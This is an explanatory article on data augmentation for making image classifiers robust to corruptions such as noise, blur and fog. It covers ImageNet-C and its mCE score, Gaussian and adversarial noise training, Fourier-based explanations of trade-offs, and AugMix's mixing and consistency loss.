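# Data augmentation for robustness to image corruptions, and how to tell whether the gains generalise

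## Corrupted images and how robustness to them is scored

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as toucans and pelicans. Most classifiers learn from fairly clean photographs, and they make many more mistakes when the pictures are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. Researchers call such a change a corruption if it leaves the subject recognisable. A common remedy is data augmentation, which means altering the training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. This works well on the standard test, but it is harder to establish whether the gain carries over to other corruptions. The answer depends on what the test contains and how researchers compute its score.

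*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reported that modern classifiers of the time had an error rate of 22% on ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and 64% on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted copies of ImageNet pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that recent models' scores on tests from that period are saturating, though the web images used to train those models already include plenty of blur and JPEG damage.

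### The test images

The version of ImageNet that most of this research uses has 1,000 categories, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by running the validation images through 15 corruption programs at five severities each. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million test images in total.

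The corruptions fall into four families. The noise family has Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause. The blur family has defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur (from quick camera movement) and zoom blur (from rapid camera movement towards the object). The weather family has snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight. The digital family has contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or shrinks small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

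Programs add all of these corruptions to existing photographs. They vary the effect where they can, so each image gets its own fog cloud, and the severities range from barely noticeable to ruinous. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the benchmark's code page, asks researchers to test on the saved files rather than regenerate the corruptions in memory, so that everyone scores the same images.

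Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide four extra corruptions for validation, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (more or less vivid colour). Researchers can use these to tune a method's settings without using the 15 test corruptions. For quicker experiments, they can use CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten categories.

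### The network and its training

Most of the experiments use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNet family in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, while investigating why deeper networks sometimes trained worse than shallow ones. Their plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than their plain 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. They then added shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output so that the block has to learn only the difference between the two. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%.

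Even an ordinary ResNet-50 is trained with some augmentation. He et al. took a random 224-by-224-pixel crop from each training image or its mirror image, and shifted the colours slightly. The label stays the same because a mirrored toucan is still a toucan, and a network that learns to label both versions alike learns to ignore which way the bird faces. Robustness research applies the same idea with stronger or more unusual alterations.

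Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little longer on new or altered images, which takes less computation than training from scratch. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for instance, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five passes over images processed with a filter that evens out contrast, which slightly improved its performance on nearly all the corruptions.

Augmentation methods are compared on one ageing network, ResNet-50, because the choice of network can affect the score far more than the augmentation does. In the 2019 results, a larger network, ResNeXt-101, beat ResNet-50 by 14.5 points on ImageNet-C's main score without any special augmentation. That is a larger gain than several augmentation methods on the benchmark's own leaderboard achieve with ResNet-50.

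### From error rates to mCE

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right, and clean error is the share it gets wrong. Corruption error is the share of corrupted test images that it gets wrong, averaged over the five severities. This raw figure would be enough for many purposes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich go a step further, because the corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog often hides an object; a change of brightness seldom does. They therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous in image recognition. If E(c, s) is the error on corruption c at severity s, then

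CE_c = Σ_s E(c, s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c, s)

where both sums run over severities 1 to 5. (They call this ratio "Corruption Error" too, which invites confusion with the raw figure; the abbreviation CE is safer.) The mean of the 15 CE values is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

For example, if a network gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of the images wrong at the five severities of a corruption, its errors sum to 300. If AlexNet's errors sum to 350, the network's CE is 300/350, or 85.7%, while its raw corruption error is the average of its five errors, 60%.

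An mCE of 100% therefore means that a model does as badly as AlexNet on average, not that it gets every image wrong. SqueezeNet, a small network, scored above that, at 104.4%. A standard ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, with CE values from 57% on brightness to 89% on glass blur. Because mCE is an average, a method that does very well against noise but doesn't help against blur can still get a middling score.

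Dividing by AlexNet's error also means that the same gain in accuracy lowers the mCE more on corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% on impulse noise and only 56.5% on brightness. If a new method gets 10 percentage points more of the images right, its CE falls by about 11 points on impulse noise and by nearly 18 on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, even one with 100% error everywhere, but the choice changes how much each corruption affects the mCE.

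A network can also get a low mCE just by being a better classifier overall, so mCE is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. To separate robustness from accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing by AlexNet's result. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. AlexNet's error rose from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 78.9% on corrupted ones, an increase of about 35 points, while ResNet-50's rose by about 37 points from a much lower starting point. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy.

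### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives the ordinary ResNet-50 both an mCE of 76.7% and an accuracy of 39.2%. The other rows below come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results or from simple arithmetic.

| Measure on ImageNet-C | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Better when |
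|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.2% | higher |
| Raw error | 60.8% | lower |
| mCE | 76.7% | lower |
| Relative mCE | 105.0% | lower |
| Corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 0.52 | higher |

mCE and raw error are easy to confuse. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, one of the better-known augmentations, has a raw error of 51.7%, about nine points better than the 60.8% of the same network trained without it. Its mCE, however, is 65.3%, and comparing that figure with the untreated network's raw error would wrongly suggest that AugMix does harm.

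Recent papers use different conventions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports accuracy for clean images, where higher is better, and mCE for corrupted ones, where lower is better. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses the ratio in the last row of the table. A network can raise this ratio by doing worse on clean images. One with 40% corrupted accuracy and 50% clean accuracy scores 0.80, while one with 56% and 80% scores only 0.70, even though it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues average the raw errors on CIFAR-10-C, without dividing by AlexNet's.

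The test images can differ as well. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, the hardest of the benchmark's five levels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the usual 15 plus the four extras, which are slightly easier on average, judging by AlexNet's errors. Baselines can also differ. Lopes and colleagues, whose augmentation pastes patches of noise into images, started with a ResNet-50 at 80.6% mCE, according to the benchmark's code page, so their method improved it by more than a comparison with the usual 76.7% suggests. Two networks are therefore safe to compare only if the same people scored both in the same way. In *Larger is not Better*, a survey of the field, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found the published evaluations so inconsistent that they built their own test suite and retested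 the popular networks on it.

### Average damage and deliberate attack

All these scores are averages over corruptions that nobody designed for a particular network. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, the attacker searches for a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes one specific classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that the classifier is right when a corruption is drawn at random from some set, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any change within a small size limit can force.

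A network can become more robust to corruptions without resisting attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, and found that it still made a network's answers much steadier under ordinary small changes such as slight blur or shifts in brightness. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, training against attacks also substantially lowers accuracy on normal images, whereas Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) note in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that work on corruption robustness often improves that accuracy slightly.

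### The rule against training on the test

Researchers who test on ImageNet-C may train on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and anyone who does should say so clearly. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a classifier copes with corruptions it has not seen before, much as a person can recognise a friend in a photograph with an unfamiliar Instagram filter.

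Without the rule, a researcher could easily get a good score by adding the benchmark's 15 corruptions to the training images. Mintun and colleagues call the network's adaptation to them trivial. The score would show that the network had learned those 15 corruptions, but not that it could handle the others that a camera produces in use. In earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, networks trained on one type of blur did not become robust to other types. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the problem as memorisation, meaning that the network learns the particular corruptions in its training set and still performs poorly on new ones.

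The rule covers training but is less clear about what may be done afterwards. Schneider and colleagues left ResNet-50's learned weights alone but let the network recompute some internal averages from the corrupted test images, without their labels. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2% when it could use all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity, and to 65.0% with batches of only eight. They argue that this is realistic because a car in a sandstorm films the same sandstorm for some time. That is fair for a car, but less so for a service that receives one corrupted photograph at a time. They sensibly report the adapted scores next to the ordinary ones.

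Even within training, the rule is looser than it sounds. Hendrycks and Dietterich expressly permit other distortions, giving uniform noise as an example. Like the Gaussian noise in the test, uniform noise adds random variation to every pixel, and a casual viewer would struggle to tell the two apart. Researchers have mostly followed the rule as written, by leaving out the forbidden operations. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), for example, includes a noise augmentation among its comparisons but drops the types of noise that occur in its test sets. Those test sets include counterparts of ImageNet-C-bar, a later collection of corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose for being unlike the original 15.

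Mintun and colleagues doubt that excluding augmentations identical to the test corruptions is enough to make those corruptions unseen, because different code can produce images that look much like a test corruption. "Unseen" could mean either that a corruption's code never ran during training or that the corruption looks unlike anything in the training images.

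## Training on random and adversarial noise (ANT)

A network trained on one kind of noise may fail on another, even if the two look alike to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found that some networks trained to perform well on one kind of noise did little better than guessing on another.

### Training on one distortion at a time

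Geirhos and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that people and networks could take the same test. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, including low contrast, blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, with every amount between two limits equally likely. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

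The specialised networks did far better than human volunteers on the distortions the networks were trained on, though the volunteers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored near chance (one in 16, or about 6%) on uniform noise, and so did the network trained on uniform noise when tested on salt-and-pepper noise.

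Training on a wider mix of distortions did not solve the problem. Two networks were each trained on eight distortions, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both learned all eight, but each got only 11 to 14% of images right on the noise left out of its training, compared with more than 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation with distortions might not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

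Even where the training worked, the networks made different mistakes from people. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for lopsided confusions in the same networks, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People's answers were lopsided for 71% of category pairs, usually only slightly, compared with 50% for the specialised networks and 58% for those trained on mixtures. Both groups of networks were more accurate than the people.

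### Gaussian noise with a better recipe

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much better result from Gaussian noise, in which small changes to a pixel are common and large ones rare. They started with a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet and fine-tuned it. In each batch, the group of images that a network processes before its weights change, they added noise to half the images and left the other half clean. For the noisy half, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

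E_(x,y) E_δ [ L( f_θ( clip(x + δ) ), y ) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here x is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the network. The noise δ contains a separate random number for every value in the image, and "clip" limits the noisy image's values to the range from 0 to 1. L is the loss, which grows as the network's probability for the correct label falls. The two E's average the loss over the training images and over the random noise.

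The strength of the noise, set by its standard deviation σ, matters a great deal. Rusak and colleagues got the best results with a σ of about 0.5, which is half the distance from black to white. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is weaker, with σ between 0.08 and 0.38. Training with the stronger noise raised accuracy on the whole of ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, and on the 12 corruptions outside the noise family from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper, rose from 24% to 57%. Training on one kind of noise therefore helped a lot with another, which it had failed to do in 2018.

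They also tried drawing σ from the five noise strengths used in the test. This raised accuracy on the noise family from 58% to 65%, but accuracy on the other corruptions was only 45.2%. The two networks scored almost the same on the full benchmark, so the total score does not show that the network trained on the test's strengths had fitted the test's noise more closely and gained less on other corruptions.

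To explain why noise training worked here but not in the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far more severe noise. The difference in raw size is small, since the strongest uniform noise in that study, which ranged up to 0.9 in either direction, has a standard deviation of about 0.52. But Geirhos and colleagues had first turned the images grey and cut their contrast to 30%, so their strongest noise was more than three times as strong relative to the image. They also trained on much weaker noise, however, so severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

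The clean half of each batch may well matter too. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a different network, Inception-v3, with noise of varying strength on every image. Rusak and colleagues report that this raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 38.8% to 42.7%, while their own recipe, with a σ of 0.4, raised the same type of network from 41.6% to 49.5%. But they fine-tuned the network, whereas the earlier team trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clean images.

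Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, did isolate them. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and chose the best noise level separately for each scheme. Noise on every training image lowered accuracy on the corrupted pictures from 47.5% to 46.7%, while noise on half of them raised it to 55.2%. (Clean accuracy fell by about three points in the half-and-half scheme, from 86.6% to 83.8%.)

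Their explanation is geometric. If an image consists of d numbers, the length of the noise (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is almost always close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so noise with a σ of 0.05 nearly always has a length of about 2.77. Nearly all noisy copies of a picture therefore lie on a thin shell at that distance from the original. If a network trains only on these copies, the objective doesn't require it to perform well inside the shell, where pictures with weaker noise lie, or at the centre, where the clean picture is. Kireev and colleagues measured the loss at many noise strengths and found that it was lowest near the training strength and higher for weaker noise. They call this σ-overfitting. Adding clean images to the training data reduces the problem, although some of it remained at intermediate strengths on the ImageNet subset.

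A network trained on noisy images can still misclassify many new images with that kind of noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise (σ = 0.15). It reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

### Noise in patches

Patch Gaussian is a simple variant of noise training that adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the picture. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* to combine Gaussian noise with Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square and often improves clean accuracy. The method resembles ordinary noise training when the square is large, and Cutout when the noise is very strong, because little of the picture then survives inside the square.

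Lopes and colleagues report an mCE of 75.3% for their plain ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian lowered it to 71.4%, and ordinary Gaussian noise to 73.9%. When they excluded the noise corruptions, Patch Gaussian's improvement shrank from 3.9 points to 2.7, so the gain did not come only from noise. They chose the patch size and noise strength by testing on Gaussian noise. They say this avoids overfitting to the benchmark, but that is doubtful because Gaussian noise is one of its 15 corruptions.

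The tuned full-image noise of Rusak and colleagues later did better. It reached 47.1% accuracy outside the noise family, against 43.7% for Patch Gaussian.

### Adversarial noise training, step by step

Gaussian noise is only one kind of random noise. Adversarial noise training (ANT) searches for the noise distribution that most harms the classifier's performance and trains the classifier on noise drawn from it. The same distribution has to work on any image, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack computes a separate change for each one.

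A second, very small network called the generator produces the noise. Its input z is Gaussian noise and its output is the altered noise δ = g_φ(z), where φ stands for the generator's weights. Rusak and colleagues train the two networks against each other:

min_θ max_φ E_(x,y) E_δ [ L( f_θ( clip_ε(x + δ) ), y ) ], with the length of δ fixed at ε

Training updates the generator to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. The generator has four layers of 1×1 convolutions, which compute each output pixel from only the input pixel at the same position. The noise at one pixel is therefore independent of the noise at every other pixel, so the generator cannot produce shapes or patterns.

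Without a limit, the generator could raise the loss by making the noise strong enough to hide the image. The program therefore rescales every noise sample to a fixed length ε, taking clipping into account. For the 1×1 version, ε is 135, the average length of clipped Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.5. The generator can therefore change only the shape of the noise distribution, for example from many medium-sized changes to a few extreme ones.

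The training then goes as follows:

1. Start with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and a generator whose initial weights give Gaussian noise.
2. Update the generator so that its noise raises the classifier's loss.
3. Update the classifier on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from saved earlier generators.
4. Alternate between these updates and save a copy of the generator at regular intervals.
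5. After every third of a pass over the training images, train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier and put it in place of the old one.

The saved generators keep the classifier robust to earlier noise while it adapts to the latest. Without them, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-C, and from 47.7% to 46.5% on its non-noise corruptions. Both figures are slightly worse than those from plain Gaussian training, so ANT's advantage depends on the saved generators. ANT also restarts the generator because it can get stuck producing noise that no longer does much harm, and a new one may find a weakness that the old one missed.

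ANT defends very well against noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how long the noise vector had to be before a network misclassified the typical image. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a threshold of 39 for Gaussian noise but only about 16 for noise from a newly trained generator. Training on Gaussian noise raised these thresholds to 75 and 32, and ANT raised them to 137 and 95.

Training the networks against each other may matter less than the variety of noise this produces. A classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions still scored 51.1% on ImageNet-C, and 47.3% when the noise corruptions were excluded. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, ANT and Gaussian noise training both scored 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary network.

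Snow and rain form small streaks and blobs, which noise drawn independently at each pixel cannot reproduce. Rusak and colleagues made a second version with 3×3 windows in one of the generator's layers, so that noise at neighbouring pixels can be related. They lowered ε to 70 to offset the generator's extra freedom. Accuracy on snow rose to 39%, compared with 36% for the 1×1 version and 33% for the ordinary network. But accuracy fell by one to three points on each of the four blurs, and the average outside the noise family was slightly lower than with the 1×1 version.

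### The ranking without the noise family

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 after each kind of training, as reported by Rusak and colleagues in 2020. It includes AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of a picture, for comparison. The last column is the average accuracy on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | Without the noise family | Noise family only |
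|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 27% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% | 58% |
| Gaussian noise at the test's strengths | 49.2% | 45.2% | 65% |
| ANT, 1×1 | 51.1% | 47.7% | 65% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 50.4% | 47.0% | 64% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% | 40% |

On the full set of 15 corruptions, both versions of ANT beat training on Gaussian noise, and AugMix is last among the augmentations. When the noise corruptions are excluded, AugMix comes first, 2.7 points ahead of the 1×1 version of ANT. The 1×1 version's lead over Gaussian noise shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.6, and the 3×3 version drops just below Gaussian noise.

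The three noise corruptions make up only a fifth of the benchmark, but they account for nearly two thirds of the 11.9 points that the 1×1 version of ANT gained over the ordinary network on the full test. They account for less than a third of AugMix's gain.

These noise gains are still useful because cameras produce noise in dim light. Someone who expects noisy pictures and little else might sensibly choose ANT over AugMix. The full score is a poor guide to how either would do on a corruption that nobody had in mind during training, and the column without noise is more informative.

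Rusak and colleagues also combined the 3×3 version with Stylized ImageNet, which repaints the training pictures in the styles of paintings. The combination gave the best result on both measures, 52.6% on the full test and 50.6% without noise, though its lead over AugMix without noise was only 0.2 points. Clean accuracy fell by two points.

### Does the 3×3 version overlap with the test?

Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets if the network had trained on a corruption from the test. They bracketed the full ImageNet-C scores of Gaussian training, Patch Gaussian and the 1×1 version of ANT. They did not bracket the 3×3 version, arguing that its noise, which is correlated between neighbouring pixels, differs enough from the test's noise to avoid overfitting to it.

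The paper's own results give little support to the claim that the 3×3 noise is very unlike the test's noise. If it were, we would expect the 3×3 version to lose some accuracy on the noise family. It scored 65%, 64% and 64% on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, while the bracketed 1×1 version scored 65%, 66% and 64%. Even the network trained on Gaussian noise at the test's exact strengths did hardly better, at 67%, 65% and 64%.

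The test's noise can also enter the training directly. Kireev and colleagues observe that the generator takes Gaussian noise as input and has a shortcut from its input to its output. Some of that noise therefore remains in the final result, and replaying old generators adds more. For this reason, they mark the 3×3 version as partly trained on the test's corruptions.

The network may have become robust to noise in general, which was the goal, and the scores are consistent with this. But the same argument would also justify removing the brackets from the 1×1 version. It seems fairer to treat both versions alike and compare them on corruptions outside the noise family, where they score 47.0% and 47.7%.

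Removing the noise family may not remove all the overlap, because snow is among the 12 corruptions still averaged. Rusak and colleagues say the noise learned by the 3×3 version looks similar to the snow corruption, and they credit that similarity for the better score on snow. AugMix may benefit in a similar way, since Rusak and colleagues note that one of its operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, resembles JPEG damage.

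### Why noise training can hurt on fog and contrast

Noise training improves performance on some corruptions outside the noise family and worsens performance on others. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* using the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or sharp edges.

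Most of the content of a natural image is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. Many blurs also remove or alter fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies. According to Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noise relies less on fine detail and more on the low frequencies. This should make it more robust to noise and blur, but more vulnerable to corruptions that alter the low frequencies.

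Fine detail carries useful information. One network was trained on ImageNet pictures from which nearly everything except the highest frequencies had been removed. It still classified more than half of the pictures correctly, although a person could barely see anything in them.

To test the explanation, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always with the same total strength, and recorded the errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When random noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

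The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C mostly fit this account. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% and on glass blur from 57% to 80%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast from 82% to 57%. Accuracy on motion blur and defocus blur also fell slightly, which the simple version of the account doesn't predict. Filtering fine detail out of every image before it reached the network gave nearly the same average accuracy as noise training, 83%, and also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

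Training on noise that matches the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to make a network robust to it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency noise with the same average frequencies as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but not low frequencies, because these contain most of the picture.

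The size of the losses also depends on the training recipe. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise to every training image lowered accuracy on fog by 17 points, and adding noise to half of them lowered it by 10. The accuracy of Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 fell only from 46% to 44% on fog and did not change on contrast. The 1×1 version of ANT raised accuracy on contrast by four points. The pattern may also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

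Yin and colleagues took the trade-off as a reason to use more varied augmentations. They removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations that other researchers had tuned for clean accuracy. Training with the remaining operations gave an average accuracy of 86% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83% for Gaussian noise, and 95% on both fog and contrast. Lopes and colleagues caution that some of the many remaining operations may still be related to the test corruptions.

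### Ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate harmful change for each training image. The parameter ε limits the size of this change, and in the most common version it is the most any pixel value can change. This training makes networks much harder to attack, and it might also help with milder, accidental damage.

Rusak and colleagues found the opposite when they tested networks that other teams had already trained. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training had 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten points below an ordinary one, and a ResNet-152 fell from 45.0% to 35.0%. Accuracy fell most on fog and contrast, where the ResNet-152 dropped from 49.1% to 4.6% and from 42.8% to 9.3%, respectively. Accuracy rose on some corruptions, such as pixelation, where the ResNet-50 improved from 45% to 53%.

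Kireev and colleagues dispute the conclusion that adversarial training does not help with corruptions. They argue that earlier studies used networks trained to resist attacks and never adjusted the perturbation limit, ε, for corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 74.6%. Adversarial training with the usual ε of 8/255 reduced this to 73.8%, in line with the earlier findings, but an ε of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. Training with the larger ε lowers clean accuracy so much that accuracy on corrupted images also falls.

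A version of adversarial training that limits the total length of the change to a picture worked best with a limit, ε, of 0.1, although most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C move a picture more than ten times as far. It scored 83.4% without training on any corruption from the test, close to the 85.0% of a network trained on Gaussian noise. Kireev and colleagues chose ε using scores on the test corruptions, but the results hardly changed when they repeated the choice with the benchmark's four validation corruptions.

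The evidence is much weaker for larger images. On the 100-category ImageNet subset, the best of these ordinary versions raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, while the 3×3 version of ANT reached 57.7%. The paper's refinement, which applies adversarial perturbations inside the network as well as to the image, reached 48.8%. Adding it to ANT raised accuracy by another 0.6 points.

The smaller limit did not fix the weakness on fog and contrast either. With the best setting on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% on contrast. Both scores had already dropped at the smallest limit Kireev and colleagues tried, which was a tenth of the best one.

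## Mixing simple image operations: AugMix

Training on noisy images tends to make a network better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. Yin and colleagues avoided this trade-off with a mixture of simple operations, and AugMix develops the same idea. It alters a picture with several short, random chains of operations, such as a small rotation followed by a colour change, and blends the results with the original. It also trains the network to produce similar predictions for the original and the blended versions.

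### The operations and their source

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, a 2018 method that searches for the combination of image operations that gives a network the best accuracy on a particular task. The search takes a great deal of computation because it involves trying many combinations and gradually favouring those that score well. Two of AutoAugment's creators, Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph, later worked on AugMix.

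*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that AutoAugment has fourteen types of operation. Some rotate, translate (shift) or shear (slant) the image. Others change its colours, such as posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, and solarize, which inverts the brightest pixels.

For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, because these may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur. AugMix therefore follows the benchmark's rule, though its remaining operations may still resemble some of the test corruptions. They removed the same operations from AutoAugment before comparing it with AugMix, so the version they tested differs slightly from the one the search selected.

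AutoAugment is still in use, for example in a training recipe for CIFAR images in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026). TrivialAugment, a simpler successor, applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, often at greater strength than AutoAugment, and needs no search or tuning. According to *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, it matches or beats AutoAugment, though its stronger distortions can destroy the content that the label describes.

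### How AugMix builds a picture

With its default settings, AugMix makes a new training picture in five steps:

1. Draw three random weights that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which by default makes every such combination equally likely.
2. Make three chains, each with one, two or three randomly chosen operations. Each operation gets a random strength, such as a rotation of 2 degrees or of −15.
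3. Apply each chain separately to the original picture.
4. Multiply each of the three results by its weight and add them together, pixel by pixel.
5. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which by default makes every value equally likely, and blend the mixture with the original.

If x is the original and x_mix is the result of step 4, the final picture is

x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_mix

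Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the original, and the three chains change it to 120, 80 and 160. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture's value is 60 + 24 + 32 = 116. If m is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 116 = 109.6.

Mixing adds variety while limiting the damage. A single long chain would also produce varied pictures, but because each operation would act on the output of the one before, the result could soon look nothing like the original. AugMix can use up to nine operations per picture, but never more than three in a row. The final blend then gives the original half the weight on average, which shrinks the remaining change. In the example, the mixture differs from the original by 16 and the final picture by only 9.6.

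The mixed images don't look natural, since a rotated or shifted copy shows up as a faint ghost over the original. They only need to keep the subject recognisable, so that the label stays correct. Some operations can make the label wrong even without mixing. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (Matymov, Tran and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong rotation can turn a handwritten 9 into a 6, and Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that makes a bird look like a different species.

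### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two blended pictures from each original and runs all three through the network. For each one, the network gives a probability for every category. Call these predictions p_orig, p_1 and p_2. The training then minimises

L(p_orig, y) + λ·JS(p_orig; p_1; p_2)

The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the network's prediction for the original image with the correct label y. The second term, weighted by λ, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. The blended images affect training only through this term, which pushes the network to make the same prediction for all three images.

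To calculate the divergence, take the average M of the three predictions, measure how far each prediction is from M, and average the three results:

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p_orig ‖ M) + KL(p_1 ‖ M) + KL(p_2 ‖ M) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is the sum, over all categories, of the first probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second.

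A network choosing between toucan and pelican might assign them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image, and 0.6 and 0.4 for each of the two blended images. The average of the three predictions, M, is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence from M is about 0.116 for the original and 0.023 for each blended image. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these three values, about 0.054 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the three predictions were identical.

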